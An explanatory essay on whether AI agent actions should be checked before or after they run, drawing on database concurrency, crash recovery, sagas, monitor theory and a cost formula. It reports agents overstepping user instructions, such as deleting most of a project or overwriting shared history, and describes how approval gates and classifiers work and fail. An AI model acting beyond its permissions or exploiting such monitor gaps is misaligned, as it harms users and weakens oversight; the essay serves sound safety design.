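# Letting AI actions run before they are checked: optimistic execution, deferred verification and upfront checking

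## Checking an AI's action before or after it runs

In an AI agent, a language model picks the next step of a task and other software carries it out, by running a command, changing a database or sending a message. Some of those steps will be wrong, so most agent systems include a check. The system can hold a step until it passes the check, or it can run the step on the assumption that it is acceptable, check it afterwards, and undo it if the check fails. Engineers call the second approach optimistic execution, and it is much older than AI agents. Some databases let transactions proceed and cancel the ones that turn out to conflict. Processors guess which way a program will branch, compute ahead, and discard the work if the guess was wrong. Optimistic rollups, a family of blockchain systems, accept a posted result provisionally and leave a period in which anyone can dispute it.

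### The gate and its two costs

A gate is a checker that an action must pass before it takes effect. It can be a person clicking "approve", a list of forbidden commands, a second AI model, or some mix of these. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common mix in which rules that always deny come first, then rules that always allow, and a person judges whatever is left.

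Checking each action before it runs slows an agent down. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, had an AI model approve each command that a coding agent proposed, and the median decision took 3.2 seconds. At that rate, a session of 300 commands would take about a quarter of an hour longer. Whether the delay matters depends on the job. Of 20 deployed agents that *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) covers in detail, only five had to respond in real time. The other 15 could take longer, in some cases because the alternative was days of human work.

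The second drawback is false rejection, when the gate blocks an action that was fine. Designers can usually reduce false rejections only by letting more bad actions through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a gate used in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Auto mode replaces most of the agent's approval prompts with a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into "allow" and "block". A fast first stage, told to err towards blocking, wrongly stopped 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's own staff. A slower second stage, which re-examines whatever the first one blocked, cut that to 0.4%. It also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, on a test set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. That set has only 52 cases, so the 17% is rough, but an increase is expected because the second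 stage can only release actions that the first one blocked.

When approving an AI's actions takes more effort than people will accept, they get round the check. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a programmer who said that approving requests defeats the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". A fifth of the practitioners in the paper's survey said they approve by default, and a third said they had grown less careful over time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

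Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. A test in the same announcement is better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one routine prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers may have been careless because none of their own work was at risk, and Anthropic was promoting a product that blocked 89% of the same commands, but neither point explains why refusals fell as testers saw more prompts.

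Users who bypass checks can lose their work. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, and in 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically. One user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Delay and false rejection are therefore safety problems as well as annoyances, because people may switch off a strict check, which then protects them less than a looser one they leave on.

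Letting an agent act freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off area of the computer, reduces how often it has to ask for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure of 84% fewer prompts with this approach. Auto mode also lets edits to files in the project folder skip the classifier, so that routine coding doesn't have to wait for it. The user can review these edits later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. Auto mode, which is already deployed, therefore checks some actions before they run and leaves others for review afterward.

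### One job in two orders

Suppose a shop tells an agent to close its dormant accounts. The agent has to delete those customers' rows from the database, refund any credit they still hold, and email them about the closure. It identifies dormant accounts by the date of the last login. Some of the shop's regulars order by telephone and never log in, so the agent's list of 4,000 accounts includes 300 that belong to active customers.

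With check then act, the agent must wait for a check before the first deletion. The checker sees a short database command and must work out what it will do. A checker who knows about the telephone customers will refuse it, but anyone else will probably approve it, because the command is valid and looks like what the shop asked for.

With act then check, the agent deletes the rows, pays the refunds and sends the emails, and the checker then looks at the outcome. The checker can now easily see that 300 of the deleted customers placed an order last month, but those customers have already had their credit paid out and read that their accounts are closed. The longer the detection lag, the time between a bad action and someone noticing it, the more work builds on the mistake, such as a sales report that goes out on Friday without those customers.

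Checking an action after it runs gives the checker better evidence but makes mistakes harder to fix. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for checking afterwards in *GOEX*. They argued that people can judge an action's result far more easily than the code that would produce it, so systems should let agents act, provided that users can undo the action or limit the potential damage in advance.

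Wu, Chen and colleagues found a similar advantage when the checker is an AI model. They built pairs of tasks with the same request and the same command, but the command ran a tool that was destructive in one task and harmless in the other. A model that read the conversation and the command blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. When given a record of what the command had done, the same model blocked 1.0%. However, every command ran in a sealed container with no network connection, and the system discarded the container if the model blocked the command. The model therefore saw the effects before they reached anything that mattered. The result supports looking at effects before judging an action, but not releasing them before the check.

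### Four kinds of effect

What the shop can do about its mistake differs for the rows, the refunds and the emails.

The deleted rows may be restorable, meaning that a rollback can bring back the state from before the action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for this. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever undoes the action must already have the authority to write that state back. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. In the shop's case, there must be a saved copy of the rows, the agent's account must be able to write to the table, and no warehouse can have cancelled a parcel because the customer was missing from the system. A log of the deletions might meet only the first condition.

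Even a complete rollback can do harm. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, removing a table the agent had created returned the database to its exact state before the agent acted, but also destroyed a row added in the meantime. Similarly, if the shop restores the whole customer table from last night's copy to recover the 300 regulars, it loses the records of everyone who signed up this morning. It would do better to restore only the missing rows.

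A refund is at best compensable, meaning that it has no clean inverse but a further action can offset it. The shop can charge the customer again, but its books then show two payments where there should have been none. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, give the example of a booked ticket that the agent cancels for a fee. They trace the idea to sagas, which Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed in 1987 as a way to run long database jobs in steps, each with its own compensating step.

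Compensation never fully undoes an action, and a "refund" or "delete" function does not show that the remaining effects are small, as Waghmare and Sufi point out. For example, a customer who has spent the money may not answer the shop's letters. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades financial actions by how hard they are to undo. It counts a draft as fully reversible, a trade within its cancellation window as partially reversible, and the release of funds as irreversible.

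An irreversible action is one that neither rollback nor compensation can undo without excessive expense or effort. Deleting rows without keeping a copy is a clear example. Papers disagree about the email. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, because a correction can follow it. Waghmare and Sufi put any message meant for outsiders in their most severe class, even if the sender can delete it afterwards. The right answer depends on what the email contains and who receives it. If it wrongly tells a regular customer that her account is closed, a prompt apology repairs most of the damage. If the agent mixed up the addresses and sent her balance to a stranger, a second message can't undo the disclosure.

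Reading a file can also be unsafe, because it can disclose secrets. Zhai and colleagues treat reading a file as an action with nothing to undo. That is true of most files, but not of a file of passwords, which the agent may send off the machine in its next request. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a system has to check access to secrets in advance, even though the access changes nothing.

A system prepares a staged effect but holds it back from the outside world until a check passes. The shop's emails can wait in an outbox, and its refunds can wait in a batch that goes to the bank at five o'clock. This kind overlaps with the other three. For example, nobody can unsend an email, but it is harmless while it sits in the outbox. The important moment is the commit, when the effect becomes permanent. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, stages an agent's file changes. It keeps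 them in a separate store and shows the agent its files as though the changes had been made, but leaves the originals alone until the user commits.

Staging works well for files because an agent can usually carry on without hearing from anyone else. It works only until a step needs an answer from outside. If each email has to quote the bank's receipt number, the agent cannot finish the emails while the refunds are waiting. The shop can still let the agent delete the rows after saving a copy, queue the refunds, and draft the emails with a gap for the number, then have someone check everything before five o'clock.

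Sorting actions into these kinds takes judgement and is unreliable. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can call. They placed 203 above the lowest class, which includes read-only tools, and 115 of those went in the most severe class. Sufi then reviewed 148 of the labels with AI help, agreed with the draft on 75, and rated 67 of the others as harder to undo than the draft had. Some of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who might see a change and who has the authority to reverse it, which depend on the workplace and can't be determined from a tool's name.

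### Correct and acceptable

"Verification" can mean checking whether a machine computed something correctly, or checking whether an action is acceptable given what the person in charge wanted and allowed. The first question, such as whether an agent added up each customer's credit properly, has a definite answer that anyone with the same inputs can work out again.

Cryptography can, in principle, settle the first question. *Sable* (2026) concerns verifiable inference, in which a server running a language model attaches evidence that its answer is exactly what a particular model produces from a given prompt and random seed. A public commitment fixes the model in advance. These proofs take a lot of computation. Earlier systems took just under fifteen minutes per answer for models of up to 13 billion parameters, and *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of tools for governing AI systems in use,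 puts the cost for the largest models orders of magnitude above what is commercially viable.

Even if the shop had such a proof, the proof would show that this model, given this prompt, produced the command to delete 4,000 rows. It would not show whether those customers were stale or whether the shop would have wanted its telephone customers deleted.

Whether an action is acceptable depends on what the user intended, which often nobody wrote down. As Wu, Chen and colleagues observe, deleting the same files can be what one user asked for and a disaster for another. In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger correctly but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Running the action first gives the human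 or machine judging it more evidence, but the judgment still can't be proved correct and may be wrong.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not always take the same care over its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. An agent can write flawless code and still send a password file to someone else's server in the same session.

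### The question, and what could answer it

Which AI actions may run provisionally, meaning the system can still undo them, and how long may they stay provisional? Which actions must be checked first because they can't be undone?

Theory can provide the conditions an action has to meet and a formula that weighs delay and false rejections against the damage from late discovery, but the numbers in the formula have to be measured. Rollups provide a record of acting first and checking later, with real money at stake and people who would profit from cheating. However, they check correctness, so their lessons apply only partly to AI actions. Experiments on agents can isolate the effect of a check by changing only the check and keeping the task the same. Their tasks are artificial, though, and they rarely include an attacker who studies the defence and adapts to it. Records of agents in ordinary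 use involve real users and real losses, but most come from vendors or people with complaints, so they are better evidence that a kind of harm happens than of how often it does.

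## Theory: what must hold before an action can run unchecked

Much of the theory comes from work on making databases faster. When two programs change the same data at once, each can overwrite or misread the other's work. The usual protection was a lock, which makes other programs wait until the one holding it has finished. Locking is a form of upfront checking, because a program needs permission before it touches the data, even when no other program needs it.

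Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, asked whether databases could do without locks. Their main argument was that locks may be needed only in the worst case. If a database holds *n* separate items and two programs each pick one at random, the programs collide about once in every *n* transactions, and the rest of the locking achieves nothing. (A transaction is a group of reads and writes that must take effect as a whole.)

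### Private copies and a late check

Their alternative gives each transaction up to three phases. In the read phase, the program can read any data, and the system makes a private copy of anything the program changes. In the validation phase, the system compares what the program read with what other transactions have written in the meantime. If it finds no conflict, the write phase swaps the copies into the database. Otherwise the system discards them and the program starts again.

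Suppose one customer of the shop in the earlier example has $50 of credit. The agent starts a transaction to close her account. It reads the balance, prepares a $50 refund and sets the balance to zero, all in private copies. Meanwhile she phones in an order, and a clerk starts a second transaction that reads the same $50 and reduces it to $20. The clerk's transaction finishes first and passes validation, so the $20 balance becomes real. When the agent's transaction tries to commit, the system finds that the clerk's transaction changed a balance the agent had read. It rejects the agent's transaction and discards the private copies, including the refund. When the agent tries again, it sees a balance of $20 and an order placed today. Without validation, the customer would have spent $30 of her credit and still been refunded the full $50.

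The general rule is that the result must be the same as if the transactions had run one at a time, in some order. Kung and Robinson call this serial equivalence. The system numbers transactions as they finish reading, and a transaction passes if at least one of these statements is true of every transaction with a lower number:

1. The earlier transaction finished writing before the later one started reading.
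2. The earlier transaction wrote nothing that the later one read, and it finished writing before the later one started writing.
3. The earlier transaction wrote nothing that the later one read or wrote, and it finished reading before the later one did.

The clerk's transaction fails all three, because it wrote the balance while the agent was using it.

This kind of validation is exact and takes little compute because it only compares lists of items. It doesn't examine whether the transaction was a good idea. Kung and Robinson assume that each transaction, run alone, leaves the database in a valid state. If none of the 300 telephone customers orders while the agent is working, the agent's transaction conflicts with nothing and the database deletes them all.

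Kung and Robinson's optimistic method still restricts what can happen before validation. A program's changes are staged effects, which no other program can see until validation passes, so a wrong guess wastes only computing time. A program may read freely, but the system validates the answer to a query before returning it, as though the answer were a write.

### Why optimism loses when conflicts are common

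Kung and Robinson calculated how often validation would fail for a B-tree, the tree-shaped index that databases use to find rows quickly. In an index with three levels and 10,000 pages at the bottom, the chance that one insertion makes another running at the same time fail validation is below 0.0007. The calculation assumes that insertions are equally likely to land anywhere in the tree. That assumption is false for an index of order numbers, where each new order goes at the end, so simultaneous insertions conflict almost every time.

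Long transactions fail the check more often than short ones because more transactions commit while they run. Suppose each of those commits has a 1% chance of changing something the running transaction read. If ten transactions commit during the run, it passes about 90% of the time. If 300 do, it passes about 5% of the time and needs about 20 attempts on average. Failed attempts also take processor time from other work, so restarts do the most harm on a machine that is already busy.

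The system may even reject a long transaction that conflicted with nothing. It can store only a limited number of past write lists, and validation fails if it has discarded one that it needs. When the same transaction fails repeatedly, Kung and Robinson restart it while blocking every other transaction from committing, a pessimistic fallback that amounts to locking the whole database. An AI agent that works for an hour on data that many people are editing is a long transaction, and it runs the same risk of repeated rejection.

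### Nothing leaves until its causes are safe

Private copies work as long as everything stays inside the database, but eventually something has to leave it, such as a printed page, a message or cash from a machine. Researchers studying crash recovery had to decide when that was safe, and *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) reviews their methods. The systems it covers save their state from time to time, and after a crash they restart from one of these saved states, called checkpoints. Some also log events that a rerun might not reproduce, such as the order in which messages arrived.

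Suppose a bank's server deducts $100 from an account, tells a cash machine to pay out, and crashes before saving the deduction. When the server recovers from its last checkpoint, the account still has the $100, but the customer has the cash. This is called the output commit problem. To prevent it, a system must not send any output to the outside world until it is guaranteed to be able to recover the state that produced that output.

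The rule also covers whatever that state depended on. Suppose the server approved the payment because of a message from a fraud-checking machine. If that machine crashes and loses its record of sending the message, its recovered state no longer supports the payment. The server therefore has to wait until both machines have saved enough to reproduce the message before making the payment.

Systems differ in when they save events. With pessimistic logging, a system saves each event before acting on it, so output can leave quickly but ordinary work slows down. With optimistic logging, it saves events in the background, so ordinary work runs faster, but output has to wait until the events it depends on are saved, and one machine's crash can force others to roll back too. Elnozahy and Zwaenepoel's *Manetho* achieves both quick output and fast ordinary work by tracking which events each state depends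 on, but its recovery procedure is complicated.

Output commit protects against losing records, but it doesn't check whether an action is right, so a bank with perfect logs can still pay a thief. But its rule about dependencies also applies to checking an AI's actions. An irreversible action has to wait for its own check and for the checks on every earlier step that fed into it. Suppose a checker approves the wording of the shop's closure emails, which quote the refund amounts, while the check on those amounts is still running. The emails have to wait until the amounts pass their check too.

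Under this rule, "outside" means anything the system cannot roll back. The system can undo a message from one program to another if it can roll back the receiving program as well. It can't roll back a person who has read an email or a company whose computers it does not control. Two agents in the same sandbox may therefore exchange unchecked results if the system can roll both of them back.

### Transactions that can no longer fail

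Holding output back fails when the program needs a reply to it, as when the shop's emails had to quote the bank's receipt number. Designers of transactional memory, which lets parallel parts of a program change shared memory through transactions, had to solve this problem.

In 2008 Adam Welc and colleagues proposed letting a transaction become irrevocable, meaning the system guarantees that nothing will abort it. The transaction can then safely send output and receive input. Their patent, *Mechanism for irrevocable transactions*, lists three triggers for the change: an attempt at input or output, an instruction from the programmer, or a record of repeated failure. The system then locks every memory location the transaction has already read or later reads. Other transactions can still read those locations but cannot change them, so they cannot invalidate the irrevocable transaction.

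Before a transaction produces any output, the system must guarantee that the transaction will not be aborted. If another transaction has already changed something this one read, the system can still abort this one because it has produced no output. The guarantee limits the system to one irrevocable transaction at a time, because two might each need to change something the other had read, and neither could be aborted. Many other designs were stricter and let no other transaction commit while one was irrevocable.

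An irrevocable transaction is certain to finish even if it is a mistake, so any check on whether it should happen has to come before it becomes irrevocable. Locks matter for AI actions as well, because an approval can go out of date. Suppose the shop's manager approves a list of refunds at noon and the agent sends them to the bank at five. If a customer spends her credit at three, the list becomes wrong even though the manager checked it properly. To rely on the noon approval, the shop would have to freeze those balances until five or check them again just before the payment.

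### What a monitor can enforce by waiting

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied mathematically which rules a program monitor can enforce. Their monitor sees the sequence of actions that a program attempts and decides what actually happens. The simplest kind can only stop the program. An edit automaton can also suppress an action while the program keeps running, and it can insert actions of its own. (An automaton is an abstract machine that chooses its next move from its current state and the next input.)

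Combining the two powers lets a monitor hold an action back and release it later. For example, a rule might require every refund to have a matching entry in the accounts, which can be written after the refund. When the refund arrives first, a monitor that can only stop the program must immediately let the refund through or stop the program. If it lets the refund through, the program may crash before writing the entry, which breaks the rule. If it stops the program, it may falsely reject a job that was about to write the entry.

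An edit automaton suppresses the refund and stores it. When the entry arrives, the automaton inserts the refund and then lets the entry through. If the entry never arrives, the refund never goes out. The actions that take effect always obey the rule, and a program that already obeys the rule gets the same result it would have had without the automaton.

A monitor that can only stop a program is limited to rules it can check at every step, such as "never touch the password file". A monitor that can wait until a task is finished can also enforce rules about the whole task, even if the work looks wrong halfway through. Much of what people want from an agent is work of this kind. For example, an agent reorganising a code project breaks the program several times before it finishes, so a gate that judges each edit separately would block legitimate work.

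Like staging, waiting works only while the program needs no answer from outside. It also doesn't determine what the monitor should do after a mistake. Suppose an agent issues one refund without recording it, then issues and records a hundred others correctly. A monitor that releases only the longest acceptable beginning of the sequence will hold back all hundred, because the sequence stays faulty from the first refund on. Another monitor might drop the faulty refund and release the rest. Both meet the theory's requirements, which are only that the result be acceptable and that a faultless program's actions be left unchanged. Because agents make mistakes in the middle of long jobs, a designer has to decide separately how the monitor should handle the actions that follow one.

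### Releasing effects early and compensating later

So far, every method has held effects back until they were safe to release. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, release them early. Their problem was database transactions that run for a long time and make shorter ones wait. They proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, *T*₁ to *Tₙ*, each of which commits when it finishes. Every step except possibly the last has a compensating transaction, written *C*₁ for *T*₁ and so on. The system guarantees one of two outcomes. Either all the steps finish, or it runs the compensations for those that did:

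*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tⱼ*, *Cⱼ*, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps build on earlier ones. Suppose a shop records an order and takes payment, but the courier refuses the booking. The shop should refund the payment before it cancels the order, because the refund needs an order to refer to. According to Tacnode's *What Is Saga Pattern?*, a software vendor's glossary page, developers now use the same pattern for jobs that span several services, where no single database can undo everything.

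Other programs can see the effects of each step while the saga is still running, so compensation can undo the saga's own changes but not the decisions that other people made because of them. Suppose a saga reserves the last seat on a flight, and a second customer finds the flight full and books with another airline. If the saga then fails, its compensation frees the seat and corrects the airline's records, but the airline has lost a sale, and no step in the saga notifies the second customer that the seat is available.

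The compensations must also work. If one fails halfway through the sequence, the job is left partly cancelled, with no automatic way to finish. A compensating step should therefore be safe to repeat and should not need the consent of anyone who might refuse. Reversing an outgoing payment, such as one of the shop's refunds, doesn't meet this requirement because the recipient may refuse to return the money, but a designer can often put the payment last, after every other step that might fail.

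Sagas leave a larger gap for AI agents. A saga starts compensating when a step fails, usually with an error. When the agent deleted 300 active customers, its command ran without error, the next steps ran, and the saga finished successfully. Without a separate check of the outcome, no compensation will run.

### Optimistic security

Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, applied the same approach to deciding who may do what on a computer. In his example, someone with an urgent deadline arrives before the administrator and finds that the printer's settings are wrong. She could fix them, but ordinary users are not allowed to edit the settings file. Povey complained that security systems account for the risk of allowing an action but rarely for the risk of refusing it.

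Povey divided actions into three groups. The system explicitly allows legitimate actions and explicitly forbids dangerous ones. Questionable actions, such as the printer repair, fall in between. He proposed letting users perform these, recording what they did, and having an administrator undo anything unreasonable afterwards. Dangerous actions stay blocked, so even this early act-first design checks some actions before they run.

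Povey assumed that most users behave well, that they seldom need a questionable action, and that an administrator can repair the damage when one goes wrong. His formal rules require someone to certify in advance that each permitted procedure has a compensating procedure that returns the data to a valid state. The system may run only certified procedures. Each run must record, in a log that nobody can alter, what happened and how to reverse it. The system must confirm each user's identity, and only an administrator can grant permission to use a procedure.

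Under the certification rule, the administrator checks once, upfront, whether edits of a given kind can be undone, rather than judging whether each edit is a good idea. This suits AI agents well because a company can test whether it can restore a file long before it knows which file the agent will change. Povey suggested taking the same approach with software that nobody has been able to certify as correct, as long as the system can detect and reverse its changes to files.

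Povey built a prototype called *tudo* for the Solaris operating system. It intercepts a program's file operations, saves a copy of each file before the program changes it, and keeps the copies and the log where ordinary users can't reach them. If that storage is nearly full, it aborts the session and rolls it back, so that a user can't avoid being logged by filling the disk. Copies of deleted files take up so much space that Povey advised administrators to rely on ordinary backups instead, which give less protection against accidental deletion, a common mistake. He left network messages for later work because it was unclear how to compensate for them.

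The most serious weakness comes from what happens between the action and the undo. Suppose a user makes the system's password file writable, and the administrator notices and restores the old setting. The administrator still cannot know what the user did while the file was writable, because *tudo* records only what happens through it. The user can say that the change was an accident. Povey suggested a rule: if a session leaves a file less protected than before, or a user with more power, the system should undo the whole session. The same problem arises when an agent creates an access key for a company's cloud account. Deleting the key takes seconds, but it does not undo anything that someone did with it.

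Secrets raise a similar problem, since nobody can undo a disclosure. In *Crypto for optimistic transactions?*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Baker (2018) asked whether the parties to a transaction could exchange encrypted information and release the keys only when the transaction commits. Disclosure would then be a staged effect. This might help when the parties can agree on a deal without reading the contents, but an agent usually has to read a document to decide what to do next.

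Povey thought optimistic security better suited to urgent, collaborative work such as health care than to accounting systems, where he preferred strict controls because of fraud. Bykova's *What Should a Good Security Model Be?* (2004) summarises his approach as suitable only where failure is unlikely or recovery is a small burden compared with that of refusing access. It lists his five requirements as restricted entry points, accountability, auditing, the ability to recover, and deterrents.

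Deterrents are the hardest of these to apply to AI agents. An employee who abuses an emergency permission can lose her job, and knowing this deters most people. An operator can take permissions away from an agent, but there is little reason to expect that threat to deter the agent as it would an employee. Preventing abuse therefore depends more on limiting what the agent can do in the first place.

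*Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) offers one way to set the limits, by separating core prohibitions, which prevent disasters, from ancillary ones, which only make a disaster harder to cause. The system always enforces the core prohibitions and enforces the ancillary ones once a threshold is crossed. That threshold depends partly on the user's history and level of trust. After a run of bad actions, an agent under such a scheme could lose its freedom to act before being checked, without anyone having to rewrite its permissions.

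### Conditions for deferring a check

To Waghmare and Sufi's three conditions for a true rollback, the older work adds others about the check itself, about what the action makes possible, and about irreversible steps. Together they imply that a system can let an AI action run before its check if all of the following hold:

1. The system has already saved what it would need to undo the action, in a place the agent cannot alter.
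2. Someone has tested the undo or the compensating step for this kind of action, and whoever runs it will still have the authority and the means when the time comes.
3. A check will take place while the undo still works, and the checker can recognise a bad result that produced no error message.
4. Until the check passes, the effect reaches only programs that the system can roll back, or people whose losses the operator can make good.
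5. The action does not give the agent lasting new powers, disclose a secret, or interfere with the log or the checker.
6. Any irreversible step that depends on the action waits until the action has passed its check, and the facts behind that check have not changed since.
7. Bad actions are rare enough, and undoing and repeating the work is cheap enough, that acting first saves more than it costs.

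A company can settle most of these for each tool before an agent uses it. The last one depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, which varies with the task and must be measured. Kung and Robinson had the same difficulty with databases where conflicts were uncommon but still too frequent for their method. They wanted a system with "just the right amount" of locking, based on how often transactions conflicted, but left the calculation to others.

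## Theory: comparing the costs of checking first and checking later

A short formula can express the last condition, that acting first must save more than it costs. It gives the average cost per action when the check comes before the action and when it comes soon after. All costs are in minutes of work, so a loss worth an hour's wages counts as 60 minutes. The values in the table are illustrative, not measurements.

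| Symbol | Meaning | File edit | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | chance that the action is bad | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| *f* | chance that the check rejects a good action | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| *m* | chance that the check misses a bad action | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *c* | cost of waiting for an upfront check | 2 | 2 |
| *s* | cost of a check in the background | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| *L* | cost of wrongly blocking a good action | 20 | 20 |
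| *U* | cost of undoing an action | 10 | 0 |
| *D* | damage a bad action does before the undo | 0 | 10,000 |
| *H* | damage from a bad action that nobody catches | 60 | 10,000 |

An upfront check makes every action wait. It also blocks some good actions and lets some bad ones through:

Cost of checking first = *c* + (1 − *p*)*fL* + *pmH*

With a later check the agent doesn't wait. A false rejection now means undoing good work, and a bad action that the check catches has to be undone after it has already done some damage:

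Cost of checking later = *s* + (1 − *p*)*fU* + *p*[(1 − *m*)(*U* + *D*) + *mH*]

Both formulas contain *pmH*, because a bad action that the checker misses does the same harm in either order. That term cancels, and checking later is cheaper when

*p*(1 − *m*)(*U* + *D*) < (*c* − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*f*(*L* − *U*)

Checking later avoids delay, and it saves more if undoing a good action costs less than blocking it. Checking first is better when these savings are smaller than the average cost of cleaning up after bad actions that the check catches late. A more accurate checker strengthens the case for checking first because it can prevent more damage.

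The cancellation holds only if the checker misses the same share of bad actions in both orders. If seeing the effects makes the checker more accurate, as Wu, Chen and colleagues found for false rejections, checking later has an advantage the formula omits. Cutting the miss rate from 10% to 2% would save only about 0.1 minutes per file edit. It would save 16 minutes per action if an uncaught mistake caused a 10,000-minute loss but a prompt undo could repair it, as when an agent deletes a database table that has a good backup.

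### A file edit and an email

For the file edit, checking first costs 2 + 0.98 + 0.12 = 3.10 minutes on average, and checking later costs 0.2 + 0.49 + 0.30 = 0.99 minutes. Checking later stays cheaper until *D* reaches about 117 minutes. A bad edit that nobody ever notices does only 60 minutes of damage, so *D* is unlikely to get that high. If *D* is zero, checking first becomes cheaper only when nearly a quarter of the agent's edits are bad.

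The formula understates the time lost by checking later because it leaves out the work someone may have to redo when the check wrongly undoes a good edit. Redoing that work adds roughly the 20 minutes lost to a wrong block. This raises the time lost by checking later to 1.97 minutes and lowers the break-even value of *D* to about 63.

The two-minute wait is realistic for a person who approves actions between other jobs, but software is faster. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks in agents that companies use, timed an automated audit at a median of 430 milliseconds per action, with the slowest 5% taking at least 1.9 seconds. Each audit cost about a quarter of a cent. The audit ran on records of finished actions and never blocked a live agent, so these figures leave out any delay a real gate would add. Fast checkers weaken the case for acting first. If waiting for a check costs no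 more than running it in the background, *c* equals *s*, and the edit's break-even falls from 117 minutes to about 17.

In the earlier email example, the agent sends a customer's balance to a stranger, so *U* is zero and *D* equals *H*. Checking first comes to 2 + 0.98 + 20 = 22.98 minutes, and checking later comes to 200.2 minutes. The background check adds the last 0.2 minutes without reducing the harm, because the stranger already has the balance by the time the check finds the mistake.

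Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, prove that, in general, a check does not change the average loss if the agent will take the same action whatever the check finds. In their example, an agent remembers a shipping address from sixty days ago. Using the address unchecked is sensible for sending printed documents but unwise for sending something valuable, even though the memory is the same.

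They also prove that, as the damage from a mistake grows, the best choice can change from going ahead, to checking, to declining without a check. Suppose the address has a 2% chance of being wrong, declining wastes 20 minutes, and a check takes two minutes and is right 95% of the time. The agent should go ahead if a mistake would waste less than about 177 minutes, check if it would waste up to about 16,600 minutes, and decline beyond that, because even a passed check leaves too much risk.

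If *L* is the 20 minutes a person needs to write and send the email, always declining to let the agent send it loses 19.6 minutes on average, compared with 22.98 for checking first. Checking first is better than declining only if the check misses fewer than about 8% of bad emails.

In a simulated test, Wang and colleagues' gate let no harmful action through and spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information. But it approved only 44% of the proposed actions, and a broader measure, which the paper calls raw harm, was 7%.

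### Should irreversibility be a price or a rule?

The formula treats an irreversible action as one that is very harmful if it goes wrong, so a low enough error rate would justify running it unchecked. For the email, that rate is about one in 3,200. An agent would have to get roughly 9,600 emails in a row right to show with 95% confidence that it errs less often than that, and the result would hold only for emails like those in the test. A small error in estimating *p* or *D* can therefore reverse the answer where a mistake does the most harm.

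*CASEL* (2026), a design for controlling agents that use tools, avoids this by letting irreversibility limit the controller's options. The controller multiplies the estimated chance of an error by a severity score. It also classes each action as read-only, reversible, compensable or irreversible, and the class determines which options it may consider, such as running the action directly or passing it up for approval. The controller uses cost only to choose among those options.

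A strict rule of checking every irreversible action first also delays harmless ones, since a one-line reply to a colleague is as irreversible as a leak. With these numbers, an email is worth sending unchecked if the worst result would lose less than about 154 minutes. It makes sense to apply the rule when the possible damage is large or unknown, and the formula when someone can credibly estimate the most damage the action could do.

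### Waiting for information that is still on its way

The formula counts waiting only as a cost, but economists who study irreversible decisions have shown that waiting can also have value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed choices such as whether to develop wild land before anyone knows what it will be worth. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk.

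The same reasoning applies to the shop's closure emails. Suppose the shop's list of dormant accounts has a 90% chance of being right. Sending the emails gains the shop 200 minutes if the list is right and loses it 1,000 minutes if the list is wrong. Sending today instead of tomorrow gains another 30. Based on what the shop knows today, sending now is worth 180 − 100 + 30 = 110 minutes and sending tomorrow is worth 80, so the shop should send now.

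Now suppose the telephone team's order records arrive overnight and will show for certain whether the list is right. If the shop waits, it will send the emails only if the list is right. This raises the value of waiting from 80 minutes to 180, so the shop should wait. Arrow and Fisher call the extra 100 minutes quasi-option value.

An irreversible action can still be worth taking now. If sending today were worth an extra 150 minutes instead of 30, the shop should go ahead despite the risk. Irreversibility lowers the value of acting now, and the decision maker then weighs costs and benefits in the usual way. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher never claimed irreversible actions should always be postponed.

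Delay does not help by itself. Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that an option to postpone is valuable only because the decision maker learns something in the meantime. Holding an agent's email in an outbox for an hour does not make it safer if nobody reads it and no new facts arrive.

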